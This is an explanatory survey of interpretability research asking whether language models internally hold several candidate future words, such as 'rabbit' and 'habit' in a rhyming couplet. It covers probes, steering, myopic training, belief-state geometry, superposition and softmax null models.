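# Several candidate continuations held within a language model's forward pass

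## What it means for a model to hold several candidate continuations

Each run of a large language model produces only the next small unit of text. Yet researchers have found traces inside the network of words that the model writes much later, and sometimes of words that it never writes. In the best-known case, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet, following the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found internal signals for both "rabbit" and "habit", either of which would have completed the rhyme, at the line break before the second line had begun. It is less clear whether the network compared the two words or both were merely active at once.

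### How a transformer produces a word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are usually whole words and sometimes fragments. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note that the tokenizer for Google's Gemma 2 models splits "flair" into "fla" and "ir". At each token position, the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the hidden state, which at first encodes little more than the token's identity. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then updates this vector layer by layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of later Claude models, describes the vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

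Attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) do the updating. Attention layers move information between positions, always from earlier to later ones, and MLPs process the information within a single position. A forward pass is one run from the first layer to the last, and within it a later layer's output cannot reach an earlier layer.

At the end of the pass the model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and obtains a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabularies of the open models that Maar and colleagues tested run from 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

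p(w) = exp z(w) / Σ exp z(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The program that runs the model either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the next pass begins.

Earlier hidden states stay available during later passes. When the model is five words into the couplet's second line, attention can still retrieve what the network computed at the line break. An early representation of "rabbit" could therefore affect the words that follow.

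### The next token and the word due later

Every language model has alternatives in one sense, because softmax spreads probability over many tokens at every step. We can read these alternatives from the output probabilities without looking inside the network. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for close reading of model outputs, the most likely next tokens were "the" at 15.11%, "through" at 13.91% and "in" at 12.80%, but the sampled token was "concerning", at 11.76%.

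The rhyme words "rabbit" and "habit" are a different case. At the line break, the next token is "His", and neither rhyme word would sensibly start the line. If signals for both words are present at that point, they concern a position several tokens later.

The claim here is that one vector, computed in one forward pass, already carries information about a later word, such as "rabbit" at the end of the next line. This is stronger than saying that the model assigns a probability to a line ending in "rabbit". Any model does that in a sense, since one could multiply the token probabilities along every possible second line and add up the results for the lines that end that way. But a researcher has to run the model many times to get that number (Lindsey and colleagues drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate such figures), and it would exist even if no hidden state at the line break contained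 anything about rabbits.

A word counts as a candidate only if the model could still write it as part of its answer, so a word can be active without being a candidate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in their readout across a range of layers, but the final layers switched to the next token of the copied sentence.

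### Four claims of increasing strength

Reports that a model "considers" several continuations can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Rung | Claim | Observation that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hidden state carries information about a later word. | On text it has not seen, a readout names the word more often than a baseline without access to the hidden state. |
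| 2 | One pass carries several such words. | On a single prompt, signals for two or more specific words each stand clear of their own baselines. |
| 3 | Each word can steer the output. | Weakening or strengthening one word's representation early on changes whether that word appears later, and the same holds for the others. |
| 4 | The network compares the words. | Changing the strength of one candidate changes the internal fate of another, before the output step. |

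To test whether a hidden state contains information about a later token, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from that state. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyme and planning in open models, uses the simplest kind. A matrix W and an offset b turn the hidden state h into softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the token that actually appears k places later. Guessing from word frequency alone will sometimes be right, so the probe has to be compared with that baseline. In ordinary text, the study's probes did no better than the baseline at eight tokens ahead. Probes can be accurate in more favorable settings. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the position where a model chooses between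 "a" and "an". There, a probe's five best guesses included the word after the article in up to about 90% of cases, well above the rate at matched positions in other text.

Even accurate decoding reveals little about what the network does with the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far in advance, even though the task requires no planning.

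If a probe assigns 50% to "rabbit" and 50% to "habit", the hidden state may contain both words, or it may contain neither and only a rhyme sound that fits both. In the second case, the split reflects only the probe's uncertainty. Separate signals for each word are better evidence, but they can also mislead. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a problem called reconstruction by elimination. When a task has a fixed set of options, a decoder that can identify the chosen option may be able to infer the unchosen one from it, even if the network holds no trace of the unchosen one. Sion's remedy is to build pairs of prompts in which the choice stays the same and only the unchosen alternative changes. If a signal changes with the alternative, it is at least about the alternative.

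Intervention provides a third, stronger level of evidence. In a method called steering, the experimenter adds or removes a direction in the hidden state and observes the output. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that subtracting "rabbit" at the line break led to a line ending in "habit", and injecting "green" led to a line ending in "green". The second result shows that a word injected at the line break can determine how the coming line ends. It is weaker evidence about candidates, because the researchers brought "green" in from another poem and it had not been among the model's own alternatives.

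Comparison is the hardest claim to establish, largely because softmax can make two words appear to compete even when the network never compares them. Suppose there are only two words at the final position, "rabbit" with a logit of 3 and "habit" with a logit of 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the support for "rabbit" is suppressed until its logit falls to 0, the probability of "habit" rises to 88%, though nothing about "habit" has changed inside the network. Any two words trade off this way at the output of every language model, so counting this as comparison would make the claim trivially true. We would therefore expect "habit" to take over when "rabbit" is suppressed even if the two signals never interacted.

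A convincing test of whether candidates interact has to measure something other than probability, and measure it before the output. If weakening the "rabbit" representation in one layer strengthened the "habit" representation in a later layer, that would be an interaction. So would a component that responds to the difference between the two and passes on the stronger one. Showing that the two rise and fall together across prompts would not be enough, because a third signal, such as one for the rhyme sound, could be driving both.

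Evidence closer to this kind exists for a related task, in which the model has to pick one of several options given in the prompt. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) replaced the options with placeholders of about the same length. The middle layers still compressed the text in almost the same region of the network (an overlap of 0.947, where 1 would be identical), but the structure that normally builds up between that point and the last layer, including structure across the options, grew much less. Patching, which means copying in hidden states from another run, then connected this late structure to the model's eventual preference. The model has already read the options in this task, so the result cannot be carried over to words it has yet to write, but it does suggest what to look for.

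Sion makes similar distinctions in different terms, separating future-directed content from the computation that builds or transforms it and from its causal effect on the choice. Evidence for one does not establish the next. Conversely, a failed readout is evidence against a particular instrument on a particular set of prompts, not proof that the network contains no such content.

### A list of words, or a rule that many words satisfy

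A network finishing a couplet whose first line ends in "height" could hold "light", "night" and "bright" as separate items, or it could hold only the requirement that the second line end in the sound "-ight" and choose the word at the end. Maar and colleagues call a set of words that rhyme with one another a rhyme family. A direction representing the whole family may raise the scores of all its members at once, and a readout that ranks words would then show what looks like a list of candidates.

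Intervening on the model can distinguish a list from a rule. If the model holds a list, it should be possible to remove "night" and leave "light" in place, whereas changing a rule would affect both words. Maar and colleagues found that steering Gemma models towards "light" or "night" specifically worked less well than steering towards a rhyme family, which suggests that those models represent the sound more strongly than the word.

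Hanna and Ameisen found both types of signal in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. Some features (directions in a network's internal activity that tend to stand for one recognisable concept) respond to parts of a rhyme sound. For instance, the sound "-ayed" has one feature for its vowel and another for its final "d". Other features promote one specific word. The first type can also activate the second, as in the carrot couplet, where features for the rhyme sound activated the features for "rabbit" and "habit". Only word-specific signals are evidence about whether several candidates are present, because a rule by itself has no competing alternative to compare it with.

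### One pass, or an average over many

Some methods establish their results only for a collection of prompts, so they can fail to show whether any single forward pass holds several candidates. Suppose that in half of a thousand couplets the hidden state carries only "rabbit", and in the other half only "habit". Averaged over the collection, the hidden states carry information about both words, even though no single pass held both. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measures statistical dependence between compressed summaries of hidden states, and states that its method gives insight on average and does not interpret individual prompts.

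Averaging is less of a worry when it is used to build the instrument. The Jacobian lens, the readout behind the citrus example, estimates which words a hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later. The lens was built by averaging over a thousand prompts, but when applied it takes one hidden state from one pass and ranks words for that state alone. Two words near the top of such a ranking are therefore evidence about a single pass, subject to the doubt about rules and lists.

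### Forward planning, backward planning and branch awareness

Much of the relevant research uses the word "planning", and its authors define it in ways that differ at points that matter. Hanna and Ameisen require two things of a model's internal representation of a token or concept:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that token or concept at some later position, beyond the immediate next token.
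- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context in which the planned word fits.

Their simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". A representation of "accountant" that leads the model to write "an" rather than "a" meets the second condition, because the article has to match a noun the model has not yet written. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a representation of "Austin" may well be present at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from later writing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was called.

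Maar and colleagues use the same two terms a little more loosely. They define forward planning as forming representations at an earlier position that encode properties of the goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the words in between. They require causation only for *successful* planning, in which the early representation contributes causally to the goal token and the intermediate words make that token more likely. Encoding a property such as a rhyme sound is enough for forward planning, so a model can plan in this sense without having settled on a word. The causal version of forward planning is safer to use, because a representation can encode a property of the goal token without helping to produce it.

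*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives a more procedural definition. A feature counts as a planning feature if it passes two tests. The first, future-token encoding, requires that a word later in the output, the goal word, be among the top words the feature promotes when read through the unembedding matrix. The second, precursor influence, requires that subtracting the feature at an earlier position change the token the model is currently predicting, change at least one token between that one and the goal word, and remove the goal word from the output. A feature that encodes the goal word but has an effect only at the step just before it is a sign of improvisation. The researchers leave a case undecided when the goal word already appears in the prompt or when steering produces gibberish.

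Whether a feature counts as a planning feature depends on the token in question. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which matches the original line until the fourth word, "like". So by the test of Nainani and colleagues, the "rabbit" features were planning features for "like", but this example is no evidence that they were planning features for "His".

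None of these definitions requires more than one candidate. A model that fixed on "rabbit" at the line break and wrote towards it would meet all of them, and a model could hold both "rabbit" and "habit" without planning for either. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues include alternatives in their definition. They propose that good planners are forward-looking, meaning that near-term steps serve longer-term aims, and *branch-aware*, meaning that they keep several plausible futures "alive" and compare them before committing. The idea comes from control engineering, where a controller may simulate several courses of action and score each before acting.

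This proposal combines the second rung of the ladder, keeping possible continuations available, with the fourth, comparing them, but the evidence may not support that link. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues test whether a language model's hidden states before an answer carry more information about a correct answer that the model did not give than about a wrong one. A model could keep every alternative available and pass this test without comparing them.

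## Theory: why a next-token predictor may carry several futures at once

A language model learns by predicting one token at a time, so it may seem odd that a hidden state should carry anything about a word due seven tokens later. Part of the explanation lies in how training works. The loss at position i of a training text, written ℓᵢ, is −log p(actual next token), and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all positions. The hidden states at position i affect more than ℓᵢ, however, because attention at later positions reads them too. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training signal for position i accordingly. Up to a constant factor,

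signal at i = ∇ℓᵢ + Σ ∇ℓⱼ (summed over all later positions j > i),

where each ∇ term measures how a small change in the computation at position i would alter that loss. The first term improves the prediction of the next token. The sum rewards anything at position i that makes later predictions better.

A model can also achieve a lower value of the same loss by keeping more than one candidate for a future word. Suppose lines like the second line of the carrot couplet end in "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40% of the time, and the words in between give no further clue. A model that assigns 60% and 40% at the last step has an average loss of 0.67. A model that has kept only "rabbit", and assigns it 99% and "habit" 1%, has an average loss of 1.85.

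This argument shows only that the model needs both words at the end of the line. The model does not need them at the line break, because it can attend to "grab it" from any later position and compute the rhyme then. Starting early helps when the computation needs more layers than one pass has, or when the words in between depend on the ending.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a model holds information about later tokens. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because later positions will use it, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. In the couplet, pre-caching would mean that the network works out "rabbit" at the line break because later positions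 will need it to produce the line's last word, while breadcrumbs would mean that it does so because knowing the ending helps it choose the next word, "His".

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models *myopically* by removing the sum over later positions from the training signal. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never shapes those states for later use. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching improves prediction.

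They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, the correct output is x. When it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a single layer, but the model can compute one sine as each number arrives and add them up later. With the switch on 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. In the ordinary model, linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, even though it didn't help compute the current output.

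Ordinary language gave a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Myopic, but reading the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that benefit. The last row shows how much preparing for later tokens harms prediction of the current one. A model that could ignore later tokens, but received hidden states from a model that prepared for them, improved by only 0.02. At this size, breadcrumbs account for most of the useful information that earlier positions pass on.

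The balance shifted in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. They further trained models that were already pre-trained, so this result partly reflects how badly myopic training disrupts what the models had already learned. The largest of these models is small by current standards.

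In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later trained very small models on simple children's stories and found a far larger gap, 3.29 for myopic training against 2.53 for ordinary training. The kind of text evidently matters as well as the size of the model, though their version of myopic training also blocks more of the signal than Wu's does. They added a third source of future information, *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned for one position can also appear at others where it has no immediate use. A rhyme feature that helps at the end of a line might appear at the line break for this reason alone.

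Rofin and colleagues also removed features in Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further on, and measured how much it relied on each feature. Features that mostly affected later predictions contributed less to this map than features that mostly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, they trained the map on general text, so a rare skill such as rhyming could work differently without showing up in the average.

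Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting the next token interferes with storing information for later ones. They gave each token a second slot in the sequence, so that one slot makes the prediction and the other stores the information. The advantage in loss over a standard transformer grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.68 billion, but the extra slot also adds computation. Against a control with the same extra computation and no separation of roles, the advantage was 0.021 in the smallest model and 0.020 in the largest. These results are good evidence that the two tasks compete for capacity in a hidden state, but they provide little evidence that the competition grows with model size.

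### Belief states

Neither account says what form the information about the future should take. A theory of optimal prediction called computational mechanics does, for data from a *hidden Markov model*. This is a process with a set of hidden states that emits a token each time it moves from one state to the next. An observer sees the tokens and has to infer the state. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, then the belief after seeing x is

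η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Its three states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next". An observer who starts with no information and sees 0 then 1 can be certain that a random digit follows. An observer who sees 1 then 0 should consider "0 comes next" and "1 comes next" equally likely. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal odds for the next token, but the first knows that the token after that will be 0, while the second should expect a 1 with probability 3/4. A predictor that stored only next-token probabilities would confuse the two histories and so predict that later token less accurately.

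The second observer's belief also shows how a predictor can carry several futures at once. The observer assigns half of the probability to a future that begins 0, 1 and half to one that begins with 1 followed by a random digit.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for the belief state. For a three-state process called Mess3, the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the researchers found that pattern in a plane within the 64-dimensional hidden state. A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances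 between next-token probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). The RRXOR pattern was spread across layers, and the whole of it appeared only when the researchers joined the hidden states from all of them.

Recurrent networks, which must compress the past into one running state, provably need this information to predict the next token optimally. For transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens, Shai and colleagues propose the same requirement as a hypothesis that their results support. They left open whether the networks carry out the updating in the formula. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this in small models in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* and found that attention heads perform a partial version of the updating, in parallel across positions.

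Even perfect updating involves very little comparison between hidden states. In the numerator, ηT⁽ˣ⁾, each state's new weight is a sum of contributions from the previous weights, and no state's weight reduces another's. The division then scales all the weights by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged. A network could therefore hold "rabbit" at 60% and "habit" at 40%, and revise both correctly with every new word, without any step that compares the two.

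### From toy processes to language models

Later work extends the finding to large models, but the evidence is less certain for more natural data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed. A linear probe recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the belief at the last ten positions moved the next-token prediction towards the one the new belief implied, so the representation has a causal effect on the next token. Overwriting worked best in the final third of the layers. It remains unresolved whether the part of the belief that concerns only later tokens, which is the part that matters for a word like "rabbit", also affects later predictions.

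Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. He had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while he steered it towards one of eight unrelated features at each token, switching between them according to a fixed random process. A 110-million-parameter model trained only on these documents tracked which feature was active. A probe identified the feature correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer given the full details of the set-up. But a control model, trained on text in which the features switched in a different pattern, reached 52%. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore came from recognising the current feature, and only a little from information about which features tend to follow which.

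No one knows the true hidden states behind fully natural text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features arranged like a set of beliefs and found 13 promising groups. He warns of "tiling artifacts", in which several features may cover neighbouring regions of one variable and look like a mixture, even though any single feature already holds all the predictive information. In five groups, the mixture predicted the next token better than the best single feature did on at least one of two tests. Only one of those five also responded well to steering. Steering that group worked for contexts close to a single pure state but failed for contexts in between, where the model would have to be holding several possibilities.

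### Two candidates in one vector

A hidden state can hold two words by simple addition. Let **v₁** be the direction that stands for "rabbit" and **v₂** the direction for "habit", each of length 1. Then

**h** = a**v₁** + b**v₂** + rest,

where a and b are the strengths of the two words and "rest" is everything else in the vector. A later layer can read off a word's strength with a dot product. If the rest contributes nothing, the reading for "habit" is

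**h**·**v₂** = b + a(**v₁**·**v₂**).

When the two directions are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the reading is exactly b. Changing a has no effect on it.

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that in Llama 3 8B, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has to produce scores for more than 128,000 tokens. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks fit in more features by using almost perpendicular directions, so that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The term a(**v₁**·**v₂**) above is the size of this *interference*, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also explains.

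Interference can make words appear to be co-activated or competing when they are not. Suppose that a = 2 and b = 1. A third word whose direction has a dot product of 0.4 with each of the others will have a reading of 1.2, higher than b, although the network has not stored it. Suppose also that **v₁**·**v₂** is −0.3. The reading for "habit" is then 0.4, and it rises to 1 when an experimenter removes "rabbit". Because b was 1 throughout, this rise does not show that "rabbit" had been suppressing "habit". With a dot product of +0.3, the reading would instead fall from 1.6 to 1.

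Theory does not settle how much the directions for two rhyming words should overlap, so an experimenter has to measure their dot product. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that toy models tolerate interference between features that are active at different times but avoid it between features that are active together. "Rabbit" and "habit" seldom appear in the same sentence, which favours overlap, but as rival rhymes they would be active together, which counts against it. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), networks may also make related concepts share directions because of the relationship between them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts perpendicular subspaces for independent variables, but two possible endings of one line are values of the same variable, so the prediction does not cover them.

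### The additive null model

The softmax trade-off between "rabbit" and "habit" can serve as a baseline. In the *additive null model*, each word's score is a sum of contributions and doesn't depend on any other word's score. The words affect each other's probabilities only through the final softmax.

In an example with five possible endings, "rabbit" has a score of 2, "habit" has 1, and the other three have 0. An intervention then lowers the score of "rabbit" to −1.

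| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 2 | 0.56 | −1 | 0.06 |
| habit | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.45 |
| each of three others | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |

The runner-up, "habit", becomes the highest-scoring candidate even though its own score has not changed, so a switch like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not require comparing candidates inside the network.

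The null model predicts that "habit" stays 2.7 times as likely as each of the other words when "rabbit" is suppressed, because that ratio depends only on the difference between their scores. If the ratio changed for a word that the intervention should not affect, something other than the final softmax would have to be responsible.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, studies a one-layer transformer small enough to show directly how contributions to a token's score add up. In one example, the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", and the correct final token is "E". Each token's score is the sum of contributions from three paths, one directly from the current input, one through attention and one through the MLP. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" gets the highest total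 because all three paths give it a fairly high score, without any part of the network having to pick it out from the alternatives. The example shows that addition can be enough for a sensible choice, but larger models have many layers and could do more than add, so it doesn't show whether addition is all that happens in them.

### Where rivalry could occur

A transformer has four places where one candidate's strength could affect what happens to another. Of these, the null model includes only the output softmax.

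Attention contains a softmax of its own. A later position i forms a query **q**ᵢ, each available position j offers a key **k**ⱼ and a value **v**ⱼ, and the attention head returns

**y**ᵢ = Σ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ)**v**ⱼ / Σ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ).

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. If "rabbit" and "habit" are both stored at the line break, they don't compete for weight, because the head's weight on the line break scales everything it copies from there. Attention could make them compete only if the network stored them at different positions.

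Before each layer's main computations, normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size. A strong "rabbit" component makes the vector longer, so every other component shrinks when the vector is normalised. If the vector held only "rabbit" at 2 and "habit" at 1, in perpendicular directions, removing "rabbit" would raise the normalised "habit" from 0.45 to 1. In a realistic vector, most of the length comes from other content. If that content has a length of 10, removing "rabbit" raises the normalised "habit" by about 2%.

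Learned inhibition is the only one of the four that acts on a specific pair or group of words. For example, an MLP unit might compute max(0, habit − 0.5 × rabbit). If "habit" has strength 1 and "rabbit" has strength 2, the unit outputs 0. Without "rabbit", it outputs 1. Training would have to build this connection, and the arguments above for carrying several futures include no particular reason why it would.

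These mechanisms predict different things for the internal activation of "habit" when an experimenter suppresses "rabbit":

| Site | Prediction for "habit" |
|---|---|
| Output softmax | Its activation and its score stay the same. Only its probability rises. |
| Attention softmax | It stays the same where the network first computed it. Later positions receive more of it if the words were stored apart. If they were stored together, later positions receive the same amount, or less if the head was drawn to that position by "rabbit". |
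| Normalisation | Its component in the hidden state stays the same. After rescaling it rises slightly, by the same factor as every other component. |
| Learned inhibition | Its own activation rises in later layers, while unrelated words stay where they were. |

To detect learned inhibition, an experimenter has to subtract any shift due to overlapping directions and check that "rabbit" stays suppressed. When Balcells and colleagues changed a belief in the early layers, later layers often restored the original. Jerpelea had to steer at twelve successive layers for the same reason. If later layers restore "rabbit", "habit" may show no change even if the two inhibit each other.

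## Probing: how much of the future can be read from a hidden state

"Rabbit" and "habit" can compete at the line break only if the hidden state there already carries information about both. Probes are the most direct way to look for that information.

### Training and scoring a probe

An experiment on ordinary text in *Where's the Plan?* shows the usual procedure:

1. The researchers sampled 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They had a language model continue each passage with its likeliest token at every step, and saved the hidden states.
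2. For a given layer and distance k, they paired the hidden state at each position i with the token at position i + k.
3. On 1,000 of the passages, they trained a linear probe, softmax(Wh + b), to lower the average of −log p(actual token).
4. On the other 200, they counted how often the actual token was among the probe's five highest-ranked tokens.

The word-frequency baseline corresponds to a probe that ignores the hidden state. If every entry of W is zero, the output is softmax(b) for every input, and the best choice of b reproduces the frequency of each token in the training data. Such a probe always guesses the five most common tokens, perhaps including the comma and "the", and will often be right.

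A stricter baseline predicts from the preceding words. The hidden state at "New" identifies that token, so a probe can learn that "York" often follows it. Counts of word pairs in a large body of text would give the same prediction, so the probe's success would not show what the network had computed.

### From two tokens ahead to eight

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work by trying to recover tokens up to four places ahead from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. One of its methods uses a linear probe like the one above. Another uses a linear map to estimate the final hidden state at a later position, then applies the model's own unembedding matrix to that estimate.

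Pal and colleagues also transplanted hidden states into other prompts. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" over the last hidden state of an unrelated, hand-written prompt and let the model continue. If the model then produces "New York", the transplanted state must have carried that information. The most successful version replaced the unrelated words with ten trained vectors, together called a learned prompt, which helped bring out the information.

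The learned prompt worked best in the middle of the network, and at some layers it predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. At layer 14, it correctly predicted the token two places ahead about half the time. The linear methods reached about 25% there and the hand-written prompts about 20%, while a baseline built from word-pair counts reached 20.1%.

The 48% figure overstates how much can be read from a single hidden state. For tokens two or more places ahead, Pal and colleagues gave the model the words in between, so it already had "New" in its input when it predicted "York". The linear methods, which received only the hidden state, beat the word-pair baseline by about five percentage points. The intervening words may also explain why accuracy fell so slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44% at two tokens ahead, 42% at three and 37%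 at four.

The test also favoured predictable text, because it used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy two tokens ahead was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident and 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Accuracy was therefore lowest where several continuations were plausible, and those cases matter most here. A score that accepts only one token as correct will fall in such cases whatever the hidden state contains.

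Pal and colleagues also displayed the predicted words layer by layer. After "Marty McFly from", the predictions include places such as Australia and Boston in the earlier layers and the film title "Back to the Future" by layer 25. Because the display gives one continuation for each hidden state, it can show one prediction replacing another in later layers, but not whether both were present in the same layer.

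*Where's the Plan?* used linear probes on three recent models and extended the prediction distance to eight tokens. By that distance, accuracy at every layer had fallen to what a guess based only on word frequency would achieve.

A shortage of training data could produce the same result. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the study, W has about 778 million entries (151,936 × 5,120), but 1,000 passages probably supplied only about 100,000 training positions. Probes trained the same way on only 1,000 couplets did detect rhyme words at a similar average distance, which counts against this explanation, although rhyme words come from a narrower range. The result is good evidence that models do not strongly encode most words eight tokens in advance, but the probes could have missed a faint signal.

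### Whole answers and coming paragraphs

A model might carry the gist of what it will write without carrying a particular word for a particular position. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict properties of an entire answer from the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose six properties:

- the length of the answer
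- the number of reasoning steps
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the multiple-choice option that it would pick after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim

These probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and making that layer larger than 128 units did not improve the results. The probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the four possible animals and 20% for the five multiple-choice options. They still did so when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. They also predicted the length of an answer much better than the models themselves did when asked for an estimate.

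Random guessing is a weak baseline for probes that predict later text. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to introduce a duck than a camel, so a probe can beat random guessing even if the hidden state records only the pond.

Dong and colleagues also measured how accurately the probes predicted the animal at different points in the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret this as an early plan followed by more local word choice. However, they trained the probes on the prompt's hidden states, so accuracy may have fallen only because later positions store the same information in a different form.

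Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the information such a probe finds affects the story. They first repeated the animal experiment. On Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states at the first prompt's last token, from every layer, into the run on the second prompt. If those states determined the animal, the story should have switched to the first prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal did not change.

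The model could evidently get the animal from somewhere else, since the rest of the prompt was unchanged and attention could still reach it. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a plan spread over several positions could survive their test. They still doubt that the models were planning, because the words before the animal were too generic to require it. In one story a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

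Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the text of an entire paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They used Llama 3.2 3B and two methods. One transplants the hidden states into an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model write. The other uses a linear map to turn them into a vector of 1,024 numbers that summarises a passage, and a separate decoder turns that vector into text. The researchers then measured how similar the result was to the paragraph that the model had actually written:

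| Source of the text | Average similarity to the actual paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

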